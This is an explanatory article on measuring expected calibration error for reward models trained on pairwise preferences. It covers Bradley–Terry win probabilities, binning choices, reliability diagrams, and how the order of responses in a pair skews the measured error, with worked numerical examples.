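# Expected calibration error for reward models trained on pairwise preferences

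## What does a reward model's win probability claim?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a numerical score for how good the response is. Developers train reward models on comparisons in which a person or another AI system has picked the better of two responses. They then use the scores to train a language model, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The difference between two responses' scores also implies a probability that a rater who sees both will prefer the first. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far these probabilities are from how often raters actually prefer one response to the other. The idea of calibration comes from forecasting. If a forecaster's probabilities of rain are calibrated, it rains on about 40% of the days with a 40% forecast.

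### From comparisons to probabilities

Reward models are trained on preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, two responses, and a label that records which response a rater preferred. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes a typical way of collecting them. Crowdworkers chatted with a language model, saw two responses at each turn, and chose the more helpful and honest one. For a second dataset, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful response. The interface also recorded how strong each preference was. Anthropic dropped the comparisons with the weakest preferences and treated the rest as binary choices of equal weight, so the data doesn't distinguish the remaining slight preferences from strong ones. In OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*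 (2022), contractors instead ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs.

Raters often disagree about which response is better, and those who labelled OpenAI's training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Many pairs therefore have no single right answer, so the natural target for a reward model is a probability. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) defines this probability as the chance that a randomly chosen annotator prefers one response to the other.

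A reward model is usually a language model with a new last layer. Where the original layer turned the network's internal state into predictions of the next word, the new one outputs one number. The model scores each response separately. Call the two scores r₁ and r₂, and their difference d = r₁ − r₂ the margin. The Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, turns the margin into a win probability for the first response:

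p = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

In its older form, the model gives every competitor a positive strength u, and competitor 1 beats competitor 2 with probability u₁/(u₁ + u₂). Setting u = exp(r) and dividing top and bottom by exp(r₁) gives the formula above, the logistic function of the margin. A margin of 0 means an even chance. A margin of 1.1 means odds of about 3 to 1, or a probability of 0.75, and 2.2 means odds of about 9 to 1, or 0.90. Swapping the two responses flips the sign of the margin d and turns p into 1 − p. The larger of these two probabilities, always at least 0.5, is the reward model's confidence about the pair.

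Bradley–Terry models suit tournaments, but a preference dataset has far fewer comparisons per item, as Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) point out in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*. They cite a public arena that ranked 130 chatbots from more than 1.7 million comparisons, in which the average chatbot appeared in over 26,000. A response to a prompt typically appears in only one, so the reward model has to infer its score from features of the text instead of a record of wins and losses. One label also cannot confirm or refute a win probability of 0.75, so a test of the probabilities has to pool many pairs that received the same one.

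### Why training should produce calibrated probabilities

Training adjusts the reward model to minimise the log loss, which for one pair is

loss = −log p(preferred response) = −log [1 / (1 + exp(−(r_preferred − r_rejected)))]

averaged over all the pairs in the training data. A win probability of 0.75 for the first response costs 0.29 if the rater did prefer it and 1.39 if not. Raising the probability to 0.90 cuts the first cost to 0.11 and lifts the second to 2.30.

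Suppose raters prefer the first response in 75% of pairs of some kind. A model that gives all of these pairs a probability of 0.90 has an average loss of 0.655. With 0.60 the average is 0.612, and with 0.75 it is 0.562, the lowest value possible. For any true frequency q and model probability p, the expected loss is −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p), and its slope with respect to the margin is p − q. Training therefore widens the margin when p is below q, narrows it when p is above q, and stops changing it when the two are equal.

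Statisticians call a loss with this property proper. Minimising a proper loss over all possible predictors recovers the true probabilities, which are calibrated by definition. Sun and colleagues prove a similar result for reward models. If the true reward is a smooth function of the features, a suitable neural network's win probabilities approach the true ones as the number of comparisons grows. The margins also approach their true values, but the guarantee is weaker for lopsided pairs because the bound on the error in a margin contains the factor 1/(p(1 − p)), which is 4 for an even pair and about 100 at a probability of 0.99.

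The guarantee requires enough data and a correct model. The second condition is strict because score margins add. If response A scores 1.1 higher than B, and B scores 1.1 higher than C, then A scores 2.2 higher than C. Win probabilities of 0.75 for A over B and 0.75 for B over C therefore imply 0.90 for A over C. If raters prefer A to B, B to C, and A to C 75% of the time each, no set of scores can match all three frequencies.

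A second kind of failure arises when the scores come from too simple a family of functions. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with logistic regression, which is what a Bradley–Terry model becomes when the score is a weighted sum of features. The example has one input, x, which can be read as the difference between two responses in some feature. The first response wins in half the cases, with x spread evenly between −1 and 3, and loses in the other half, with x spread evenly between −3 and 1. The true probability of a win is therefore 0.5 where the ranges overlap, from −1 to 1, and 0 or 1 outside the overlap. Logistic regression can't match these steps because it always fits a smooth S-shaped curve. Even with unlimited data, the best-fitting curve gives a pair at x = 0.9 a probability of about 0.79, although such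 pairs split evenly. Predicting 0.5 for every pair would be perfectly calibrated, but the miscalibrated curve has lower log loss because its predictions are much better outside the overlap.

Large neural networks can represent far more functions than logistic regression can, so this example counts for less against them. Błasiok and colleagues also prove that a predictor is perfectly calibrated if and only if no relabelling of its probabilities, such as changing every 0.90 to 0.80, would lower its expected loss on new pairs. Temperature scaling, which divides all margins by one constant, is among the simplest relabellings. Even a mediocre reward model can meet this condition. Very low training loss does not guarantee it, because the network may have overfitted a small training set.

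### Shifting and stretching the scores

The formula depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the probabilities. Multiplying every score by a constant other than 1 changes the probability for every pair except those with equal scores.

| Change to the scores | Scores of the two responses | Margin | Win probability of the first |
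|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3.0 and 1.9 | 1.1 | 0.75 |
| add 10 | 13.0 and 11.9 | 1.1 | 0.75 |
| double | 6.0 and 3.8 | 2.2 | 0.90 |
| halve | 1.5 and 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.63 |

The first response has the higher score in every row, so these changes can't affect how often the model picks the response raters preferred.

The training loss also contains only differences, so it leaves the zero point of the scores undetermined. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* sets it by hand, shifting all scores so that responses written by contractors average 0. When all comparisons are between responses to the same prompt, adding a different constant for each prompt changes no win probability. A score of 3 on one prompt and 1 on another is thus no evidence that the first response is better. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) infers from this invariance that a single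 reward score "has no intrinsic probabilistic meaning", and recommends an additional calibration layer wherever an application needs a probability. This is right about single scores, because calibration is a property of margins and their scale. But the invariance gives no reason to think that the margins are miscalibrated. The loss does determine their scale, since the expected loss rises from 0.562 to 0.655 when a correct margin of 1.1 is doubled to 2.2. Whether training has found the right scale has to be measured.

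### Calibration and accuracy

Let Y be 1 if the rater preferred the first response and 0 otherwise. In the definition that *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of reward models from ETH Zurich, adapts from work on classifiers, win probabilities are calibrated if

P(Y = 1 | p = c) = c for every c between 0 and 1.

A reward model is calibrated if, among all pairs with a win probability of c, raters prefer the first response in a fraction c. ECE is the average absolute gap between the win probability and the actual fraction, which researchers estimate by grouping pairs with similar probabilities into bins.

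The definition pools pairs from unrelated prompts. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) uses a fixed list of items, such as musical genres ranked by different people, so it can also require calibration separately for each pair, such as rock and pop. Reward models rarely score the same two responses twice, so the pooled definition is the one that applies to them. A model can meet this weaker requirement without giving the right probability for any particular pair.

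Accuracy, by contrast, is the share of pairs in which the preferred response has the higher score. (*RewardUQ* calls it the "win rate", a term that elsewhere means how often one language model's responses beat another's.) Suppose two reward models, A and B, score the same 1,000 pairs, and B's scores are exactly twice A's. A's margin is 0.4 in half of the pairs, for a confidence of 0.60, and 2.2 in the other half, for a confidence of 0.90. If raters prefer the higher-scoring response in 300 of the first 500 pairs and 450 of the second, A is calibrated and its accuracy is 75%. B ranks every pair the same way, so its accuracy is also 75%, but its confidence is 0.69 in the first half and 0.99 in the second. For B to be calibrated, raters would have to prefer the higher-scoring response in about 345 and 494 pairs, respectively. B is therefore overconfident in both halves, which doesn't affect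 its accuracy but does raise its log loss to 0.57, compared with 0.50 for A.

A reward model can also be calibrated without being accurate enough to be useful. A model that gives every response the same score assigns a win probability of 0.5 to every pair. If the order of the responses is random, the model is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help choose between them.

Sun and colleagues argue that the difference between A and B need not matter for improving a language model's responses, because an increasing transformation of the scores changes the probabilities but not the order of the responses. The order is enough to pick the best of several responses, but not to read the margin between two scores as a prediction. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* equates one unit of score with about 174 points on chess's Elo rating scale, and treats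 a gain in score during training as a forecast of how often people will prefer the new model. If B's scores replaced A's, every such forecast would be too optimistic.

Two well-known papers on reward models use the word "calibration" for other things. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, define a response's calibrated reward as its rank on a scale from 0 to 1, meaning the share of a reference model's responses to the same prompt that it outscores. They call reward models "typically miscalibrated" because, when they plotted scores against ranks for 100 responses to each of 10 prompts, the points strayed from a straight line. The plot uses no rater labels, and ranks stay the same under any increasing transformation of the scores, so they cannot be used to distinguish A from B. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, study what happens when a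 response ends with a statement of confidence. They attached a high number (7 to 10) or a low one (0 to 3) to otherwise identical responses, and the reward models consistently scored the high-confidence version higher, whether the response was good or bad. A reward model could have this bias whether or not its win probabilities are calibrated. The ECE reported in the paper is for a language model's stated confidence in its own answers to test questions, not for a reward model's win probabilities.

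## How is expected calibration error computed from preference pairs?

Researchers can compute ECE from a reward model's confidence and accuracy, which don't depend on the order of the responses in a pair. They can also compute it from win probabilities, which range from 0 to 1 and do depend on that order.

### Definition and formula

Call a reward model correct on a pair if it gives the higher score to the response that the rater preferred. With C standing for confidence, the true ECE is

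true ECE = E |P(correct | C) − C|

where P(correct | C) is the share of correct pairs among all pairs with the same confidence, and E is the average over all pairs. Reward model B, whose margins were twice the right size, was overconfident by about 0.09 at both of its levels of confidence, so its ECE is about 0.09.

Most reward models rarely give two pairs exactly the same confidence, so researchers sort the pairs into bins and calculate

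binned ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |acc_b − conf_b|

Here n is the total number of pairs, n_b is the number in bin b, acc_b is the accuracy in that bin and conf_b is its mean confidence. The sum runs over all bins, and an empty bin adds nothing. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) calls the result "estimated calibration error" because it comes from a finite sample.

The formula is older than its use on reward models. Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht (2014) introduced it in *Binary Classifier Calibration* to compare methods of correcting a classifier's probabilities, and repeated it in the paper that others usually cite, *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning* (2015). They used ten bins and compared the mean predicted probability of a positive outcome with how often that outcome occurred. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*,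 applied the formula to confidence and accuracy instead. They found that a 110-layer image classifier was much more confident than accurate, while a smaller, older network was well calibrated. *Classifier Calibration* traces the practice of scoring people by confidence to a 1977 paper by Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues, who called it the half-range method when a question had two possible answers, as a preference pair does.

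For a reward model, the procedure has six steps:

1. Score both responses in every pair and subtract one score from the other to get the margin d.
2. Convert the size of the margin into a confidence, 1 / (1 + exp(−|d|)).
3. Record whether the higher-scoring response is the one the rater preferred.
4. Assign the pair to a bin according to its confidence.
5. In each bin, take the absolute difference between mean confidence and accuracy.
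6. Multiply each difference by the bin's share of all pairs, and add up the results.

LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) followed this procedure in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, with a public reward model and a dataset of summaries. They used ten bins of equal width between 0 and 1. Confidence is never below 0.5, so nearly all pairs fall in the upper five bins.

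Ties are the exception, because two identical scores give a confidence of exactly 0.5, which falls into the bin that ends at 0.5. The accuracy formula that LeVine and colleagues use counts a tie as an error, which creates a gap of 0.5 between confidence and accuracy even though a confidence of 0.5 is reasonable for a tie. Counting each tie as half correct removes the gap. This matters only for models that produce many ties, for instance because their scores are rounded.

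### An example with 200 pairs

Suppose a reward model scores 200 pairs, and 40 of them fall into each of five confidence bins between 0.5 and 1. A pair with a margin of 1.1 has a confidence of 0.75, so it belongs in the middle bin.

| Confidence bin | Size of margin | Pairs | Mean confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 0–0.41 | 40 | 0.55 | 22 | 0.55 | 0 |
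| 0.6–0.7 | 0.41–0.85 | 40 | 0.65 | 24 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 0.85–1.39 | 40 | 0.75 | 26 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 1.39–2.20 | 40 | 0.85 | 28 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| 0.9–1.0 | above 2.20 | 40 | 0.95 | 32 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

Each bin holds a fifth of the pairs, so

ECE = 0.2 × (0 + 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.15) = 0.09

The model is correct on 132 of the 200 pairs, an accuracy of 0.66, and its mean confidence is 0.75.

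As the second column shows, four of the bins cover margins from 0 to 2.2, and the fifth covers all larger margins. Margins of 3 and 10 therefore land in the same bin, although the first implies odds of about 20 to 1 and the second about 22,000 to 1.

### Reading a reliability diagram

A reliability diagram plots the same numbers, with mean confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. A diagonal line marks where the two are equal. In the example, the first point lies on the diagonal, at (0.55, 0.55). The next four lie below it, at (0.65, 0.60), (0.75, 0.65), (0.85, 0.70) and (0.95, 0.80). The vertical distance from each point to the diagonal is the gap in that bin.

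Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, since accuracy is lower than confidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. Published descriptions sometimes reverse this. For example, the survey *Calibration in Deep Learning* (Wang, 2023) assigns overconfidence to points above the diagonal, which would be right only if the axes were swapped.

Each point's horizontal position should be the mean confidence in its bin. Some older diagrams use the middle of the bin instead, which *Classifier Calibration* shows can move a point by up to half the bin's width. For example, if the 40 pairs in the top bin had a mean confidence of 0.99, plotting the point at 0.95 would make a gap of 0.19 look like 0.15.

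A diagram also needs to show how many pairs each bin contains, because the points alone don't show this, as Guo and colleagues note. In the example, the ECE depends on these counts even if all five points stay where they are. It is 0.12 with 120 pairs in the top bin and 20 in each of the others, but 0.045 if the bottom bin has the 120 pairs instead. Authors commonly print the counts next to the points, scale the points by bin size, or add a histogram below the diagram.

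### Could chance explain the gaps?

A perfectly calibrated model will rarely put every point exactly on the diagonal, just as 40 tosses of a fair coin rarely give exactly 20 heads. Bröcker and Smith (2007), in *Increasing the reliability of reliability diagrams*, therefore added consistency bars, which show how far the points would stray by chance if the probabilities were right. To calculate the bars, Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating model calibration in classification*, sample from the model's confidences with replacement and, for each one, simulate an outcome that is correct with that probability. They then bin the sampled confidences with their simulated outcomes and record the difference between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin. They repeat this 1,000 times and draw each bar from the 5th to the 95th percentile of that bin's differences.

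A simpler version holds the bins fixed and treats every pair in a bin as having the bin's mean confidence. The number of correct pairs then follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads from a weighted coin. For the 200 pairs, it gives these ranges:

| Mean confidence | Correct pairs expected if calibrated | 5th to 95th percentile | Actual correct pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 22 | 17–27 | 22 |
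| 0.65 | 26 | 21–31 | 24 |
| 0.75 | 30 | 25–34 | 26 |
| 0.85 | 34 | 30–37 | 28 |
| 0.95 | 38 | 36–40 | 32 |

The gap of 0.10 in the middle bin could easily be due to chance, because a calibrated model would get 26 or fewer pairs correct there about 10% of the time. The gaps of 0.15 in the two highest bins are harder to explain by chance. A calibrated model would get 28 or fewer pairs correct in the fourth bin about 1.2% of the time, and 32 or fewer in the fifth about 0.07% of the time. The same gap is stronger evidence of miscalibration at a confidence of 0.95 than at 0.85 because outcomes vary less when the probability is close to 1.

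In this example, one point outside its bar would be weak evidence of miscalibration, since about 30% of perfectly calibrated models would have at least one. Vaicenavicius and colleagues also propose a single test for the whole diagram, which uses the same simulations to calculate how often a calibrated model would have an ECE at least as large as the one observed.

All these calculations assume that the pairs are independent, which is often false for preference data. A contractor who ranks nine responses to a prompt produces 36 pairs, and an odd judgement about one response can affect eight of them. Bars that treat the 36 labels as independent will usually be too narrow. Pinson, McSharry and Madsen (2010), in *Reliability diagrams for non-parametric density forecasts of continuous variables*, studied a similar problem in wind power forecasts, where one hour's weather resembles the next. Bars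 that allowed for this dependence covered the chance deviations of calibrated forecasts much better than bars that assumed independence. For rankings, the natural remedy is to simulate whole rankings instead of separate pairs.

The bars also depend on the bins the author chose. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021), in *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, found that the diagram for 92 rain forecasts in Niger looked drastically different with 9, 10 or 11 bins. They let the data determine the bins through isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting curve that never falls as confidence rises.

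For example, a model might judge five pairs, sorted by confidence, at 0.55, 0.62, 0.70, 0.81 and 0.93, and get them wrong, right, wrong, right and right. Scoring a correct pair as 1 and a wrong one as 0 gives the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, which falls between the second and third pairs. The algorithm pools those two by replacing both scores with their average, 0.5. The sequence is now 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1, which never falls, so the algorithm stops. With more pairs, it pools larger groups. Each group serves as a bin and forms a flat stretch of the curve, at a height equal to the accuracy of its pairs.

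Dimitriadis and colleagues draw two kinds of bands on these diagrams. Consistency bands surround the diagonal and show where a calibrated model's curve would probably lie, while confidence bands surround the estimated curve and show where the true curve probably lies. Consistency bands show more directly whether a deviation exceeds chance, so *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) uses them by default.

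Isotonic regression also cannot show accuracy falling as confidence rises. If some quirk of the text inflated certain scores, a reward model could be less accurate at a confidence of 0.95 than at 0.85, but the fitted curve would be flat there. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) therefore treats flat segments caused by such reversals as a sign of miscalibration.

### Equal-width and equal-mass bins

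Equal-width bins each cover the same range of confidence, like the five in the example. Equal-mass bins come from sorting the pairs by confidence and splitting the list into parts with the same number of pairs, so their widths can vary. The example has 40 pairs in every bin, so both methods give the same bins and the same ECE.

Equal-width and equal-mass binning differ when a model's confidence is unevenly distributed. Suppose 120 of the 200 pairs had a confidence above 0.9. Equal-width binning would average all 120 together. Five equal-mass bins would split them into three bins of 40 and divide the other 80 pairs between two. Equal-mass binning shows more detail where most of the pairs are, but each of the two remaining bins may cover a wide range of confidence.

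Equal-width bins can also be nearly empty. Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, gives an example with nine predictions and ten equal-width bins, where half the bins are empty and two others hold one prediction each. Equal-mass bins prevent this, so *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification*, a study of tissue images, uses 15 of them. Dimitriadis and colleagues point out that equal-mass bins can also be unstable when many predictions share the same value, because a boundary can fall in the middle of the group and a small change can move all of them into another bin.

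### The largest gap and the signed gap

Maximum calibration error (MCE), which Naeini and colleagues introduced together with ECE, is the largest gap in any bin. In the example it is 0.15. MCE is useful when poor calibration in one range of confidence would do serious harm, but it gives the smallest bin as much influence as the largest. If a bin contains only one pair, and the model gets it wrong with a confidence of 0.96, the MCE is at least 0.96, while that pair adds less than 0.005 to the ECE of a 200-pair test set.

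Neither measure shows whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, because both discard the sign of the gap. The signed gap in a bin is mean confidence minus accuracy, which is positive when the model is overconfident and negative when it is underconfident. The average signed gap, weighted by bin size, equals the model's overall mean confidence minus its overall accuracy, however the bins are drawn.

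The next table compares the model from the example with two others that have the same confidence on every pair but rank different numbers of pairs correctly.

| Model | Correct pairs, lowest to highest bin | Accuracy | ECE | Average signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 22, 24, 26, 28, 32 | 0.66 | 0.09 | +0.09 |
| Underconfident | 26, 30, 34, 40, 38 | 0.84 | 0.09 | −0.09 |
| Mixed | 26, 28, 30, 32, 34 | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0 |

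The first two models have the same ECE, although one is correct far less often than its confidence implies and the other far more often. The mixed model is underconfident in the two lowest bins and overconfident in the two highest. Its signed gaps cancel, so their average is zero even though the model is miscalibrated. The absolute value of the average signed gap can never exceed the ECE. Listing the signed gap for every bin shows the direction of each error, including errors that cancel in the average.

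The average is still useful, partly because it needs no bins and is easy to test. If the original model were calibrated, its expected number of correct pairs would be 150, with a standard deviation of about 6. It got 132 right, about three standard deviations lower, which is very unlikely to be chance if the pairs are independent.

The calibration slope is another measure of direction that needs no bins, and *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* reports it alongside ECE. It is the coefficient on the log odds of the model's probability in a logistic regression that predicts the outcome. For a reward model, the log odds are the margin. A slope of 1 means that the margins have the right scale, and a slope below 1 means that they are too large. Assigning each of the original 200 pairs its bin's mean confidence and fitting the regression without a constant gives a slope of about 0.5,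 so the model's margins are roughly twice as large as the raters' choices justify.

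## Why does the order of the two responses change the result?

A preference pair can list its two responses in either order. Swapping them changes a win probability of p to 1 − p and switches the label between 0 and 1. For example, a win probability of 0.75 for response A with a label of 1 describes the same prediction and rater choice as a win probability of 0.25 for response B with a label of 0. *RewardUQ* calls this property antisymmetry.

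Swapping the two responses can change binned ECE because it moves the pair to another bin, and ECE averages the pairs in each bin before taking the absolute value. Errors that cancel in one order may therefore not cancel in another. Accuracy, log loss and the Brier score (the average squared difference between probability and label) are the same in both orders. For a pair whose preferred response has a predicted probability of 0.75, log loss is −log 0.75 and the Brier score is 0.0625 either way.

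### When the chosen response always comes first

Preference datasets usually store the chosen response first and the rejected one second. A program that reads them in this order calculates the probability that the chosen response wins, so every label is 1.

Suppose a model has a confidence of 0.75 on each of 100 pairs and is correct on 75 of them. It is perfectly calibrated, so its ECE should be 0. The model assigns the chosen response a win probability of 0.75 in the 75 pairs it gets right and 0.25 in the 25 it gets wrong. The next table compares these probabilities first with the label and then with whether the model was correct (1 for yes, 0 for no).

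| Win probability of the chosen response | Pairs | Label | Gap from label | Correct | Gap from correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 75 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 25 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Weighted average | | | 0.375 | | 0.25 |

*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) explains why both averages are wrong. A model is correct by definition whenever it gives the chosen response a probability above 0.5, so accuracy is 100% in every bin above 0.5, regardless of the model's quality.

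Comparing with the label gives an error of 1 minus the average win probability of the chosen response, regardless of how the bins are drawn. Comparing with correctness gives 1 minus the average confidence, provided that no bin extends to both sides of 0.5. Shen and colleagues conclude that only a perfect model could reach an error of zero, which is true of the comparison with the label. In the comparison with correctness, a model only needs to be certain. If it is certain and wrong, it gives the chosen response a probability of 0, and the accuracy in that bin is also 0, so there is no gap.

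The comparison with correctness therefore favours overconfident models. A model with 99% confidence on every pair and 75% accuracy would get an error of 0.01, although its ECE is 0.24. Reward models A and B from the first section, where B's scores were twice A's, show the same problem. A is calibrated and B has an ECE of about 0.09, but comparing with correctness gives 0.25 for A and 0.16 for B. Comparing with the label gives 0.33 for A and 0.29 for B. Either mistake would lead a developer to choose B, the worse-calibrated model.

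### Three remedies

The confidence method, the six-step procedure that LeVine and colleagues followed, compares confidence with accuracy, so the order of the responses doesn't matter. In the example, all 100 pairs have a confidence of 0.75 and the model ranks 75 of them correctly, so the error is 0.

Shen and colleagues instead enter every pair twice, once in each order, with opposite labels. *RewardUQ* adopted this symmetrised evaluation set. The 100 pairs become 200 entries, 100 with a win probability of 0.75 and 100 with 0.25. The label is 1 for 75 of the entries at 0.75, which come from the pairs the model got right, and for 25 of the entries at 0.25. Both shares match the predicted probabilities, so the error is again 0.

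A third remedy is to toss a coin for each pair and keep only the order it selects. This produces a mixture of labels without enlarging the test set, but the result depends on the coin tosses.

A similar choice exists for ordinary classifiers. *Exepected Calibration Error(ECE) and Maximum Calibration Error (MCE)*, a page in the documentation for the calibration package calzone, distinguishes the error for whichever class the model predicts from the error for one particular class. For preference pairs, the confidence method measures the error for the predicted class, while the particular class could be "the first response wins".

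### Why the confidence method and the symmetrised set agree

Shen and colleagues state that their method gives the same ECE as the confidence method. This is true if the bins are symmetric around 0.5 and no bin crosses 0.5. For example, a bin from 0.7 to 0.8 needs a matching bin from 0.2 to 0.3. Ten bins of equal width meet both conditions.

The proof starts by rewriting the formula for binned ECE. A bin's share of the pairs times the gap between its two averages equals

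|sum of (probability − outcome) over the bin| / n

For each pair, let the error e be the model's confidence minus 1 if the model is correct, and the confidence itself if it is wrong. In the confidence method, a bin whose errors add up to S adds |S|/n to the expected calibration error, where n is the total number of pairs.

In the symmetrised set, each of these pairs has one entry with the higher-scoring response first. Its probability is the confidence, its label is 1 if the model is correct, and the difference between them is e. The other entry has a probability of 1 minus the confidence and the opposite label, so its difference is −e. The differences sum to S in the upper bin and −S in its mirror image. There are 2n entries, so each bin contributes |S|/(2n), and together they contribute |S|/n. Summing these contributions over every pair of bins gives the ECE of the confidence method.

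The proof holds for tied scores if the confidence method counts them as half correct, which makes e equal to 0. In the symmetrised set, the two entries for a tie have differences of 0.5 and −0.5, which also sum to 0. Rounded scores can cause a small discrepancy when a probability lies exactly on a bin boundary, because most software assigns boundary values to the lower bin on both sides of 0.5.

### Why a single order gives a higher number

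Now suppose that the test set contains each pair only once, in any order. Take the pairs whose confidence falls in one upper bin, and split their total error S into two parts. F is the sum of e over the pairs that list the higher-scoring response first, and L is the sum over the pairs that list it last. The first group stays in the upper bin and contributes |F|/n. The second group falls into the mirror image, where the signs are reversed, and contributes |−L|/n, which is the same as |L|/n. By the triangle inequality,

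|F| + |L| ≥ |F + L| = |S|

so no single order can give a lower ECE than the confidence method with the same mirrored bins. The two are equal only if, for every bin, F and L have the same sign or at least one of them is 0.

No order gives a higher calibration error than listing the chosen response first. That order puts all the correct pairs, whose errors are negative, in the upper bins and all the wrong pairs, whose errors are positive, in the lower bins, so no bin contains errors of opposite sign that could cancel. In the example, F is −18.75 and L is +18.75. They add up to 0, but their absolute values add up to 37.5, and dividing by 100 gives the calibration error of 0.375.

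Random order does much better because each group contains both correct and wrong pairs. It still gives an average error of about 0.035 for the 100 pairs, compared with 0 for the confidence method. With 10,000 pairs and the same proportion correct, the average falls to about 0.0035. The error is higher than with the confidence method because the coin tosses split each confidence bin's pairs between two bins, leaving about half as many pairs to determine each gap. For a calibrated model, this raises the average error due to chance by about 40%.

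According to *RewardUQ*, flipping the pairs makes no difference in theory and matters only when the ECE is approximated with bins. This is true if the order carries no information about the label. But when the chosen response always comes first, the error remains even with unlimited data and no bins.

The order can also carry information in less artificial cases, such as when a dataset preserves the order in which raters saw the responses and raters lean towards the one they read first. Suppose a reward model gives the first response a win probability of 0.7 in half of the pairs and 0.3 in the other half, while raters prefer it in 80% and 40% of them, respectively. In the original order, the ECE is 0.1. Under the confidence method, every pair has a confidence of 0.7. Raters agree with the model in 80% of the pairs in the first half and 60% in the second, so accuracy is 70% and the ECE is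 0. The ECE in the original order reflects a real bias in the raters, which a model that scores each response separately can't reproduce. The symmetrised set averages this bias out, so the ECE on that set measures calibration as if each response had been equally likely to appear first.

*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) uses similar averaging in a proof about training. If raters wrongly reject the better response 30% of the time when it comes first and 10% when it comes second, randomly swapping the two responses in each labeled pair makes the error rate 20% in both positions.

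### The blind spot in an odd number of bins

With an odd number of equal-width bins between 0 and 1, the middle bin is centred on 0.5. In a symmetrised set, any pair with one entry in this bin has its other entry there too. The two probabilities add up to 1, and so do the two labels, so the bin's mean probability and observed frequency are both exactly 0.5, and the gap between them is always 0.

The TorchMetrics documentation page *Calibration Error* lists a default of 15 equal-width bins. The middle bin runs from 0.467 to 0.533, so calibration isn't checked for pairs with a confidence below 0.533, or a margin smaller than about 0.13. With five bins, this applies to pairs with a confidence below 0.6.

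Using fifteen bins on a symmetrised set can hide severe underconfidence. If a model is correct on 80% of pairs but its scores are so close that its confidence is always 0.51, its ECE is 0.29, but this method would give 0. The risk is greatest for models with small margins, and *RewardUQ* found that the win probabilities of its smaller models clustered around 0.5.

An even number of bins avoids the problem. The confidence method avoids it even with 15 bins, because each pair has only one entry, with no second entry to cancel its error. If equal-mass bins are drawn on the symmetrised set, an even number will mirror each other apart from ties at the boundaries, but an odd number will again leave a bin around 0.5 whose measured error is always zero.

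### Twice the entries, the same evidence

Entering 200 pairs in both orders produces 400 entries but still only 200 observations, because the rater's judgment of each pair determines both entries.

Statistical software will treat the two orders of a pair as independent observations unless the author accounts for their dependence. In the earlier example of 200 pairs, mean confidence exceeded accuracy by 0.09. With the confidences held fixed, the standard error of this difference is about 0.033. A program that counted 400 independent observations would report 0.023, and its confidence interval would be about 30% too narrow.

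Bootstrapping, a common way to calculate confidence intervals, draws new test sets from the original one with replacement. For preference data, it should draw whole pairs. With 200 pairs, a program draws 200 with replacement, includes both orders of each, and calculates the ECE. Repeating this many times shows how much the ECE varies. Drawing the 400 entries separately would often select one order of a pair without the other, and each half of the diagram would then look like separate evidence for the other half.

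If several pairs share a prompt, the program should draw whole prompts, keeping each prompt's pairs together. RewardBench 2, a public benchmark on which Thies and colleagues tested reward models, has four responses to each prompt. Comparing the best response with each of the others gives three pairs, and a model that underrates the best response will give it too low a margin in all three. Thies and colleagues avoid pairs by calculating the probability that each response is the best of the four. They use the Plackett–Luce model, which extends the Bradley–Terry model, and divide exp(score) for each response by the sum of exp(score) over all four.

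### The shape of a full-range diagram

A reliability diagram of a symmetrised set covers win probabilities from 0 to 1. If it has a point at (0.95, 0.80), it must also have one at (0.05, 0.20), which contains the same pairs in the opposite order. The diagram is therefore unchanged by a half-turn around (0.5, 0.5). Its left half adds no information to the right half, which is the diagram that the confidence method would produce.

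*RewardUQ* notes that overconfidence flattens the curve. Points lie below the diagonal on the right, where raters prefer the first response less often than predicted, and above it on the left, where they prefer it more often than predicted. Underconfidence makes the curve S-shaped, with a steep middle. The next table shows how often raters would prefer the first response if the model's margins were twice or half the right size.

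| Predicted win probability | Observed, margins twice the right size | Observed, margins half the right size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.99 |

The overconfident curve is nearly a straight line, but it rises steeply near 0 and 1 because it still has to reach the corners of the diagram. A diagram with ten bins will hardly show this.

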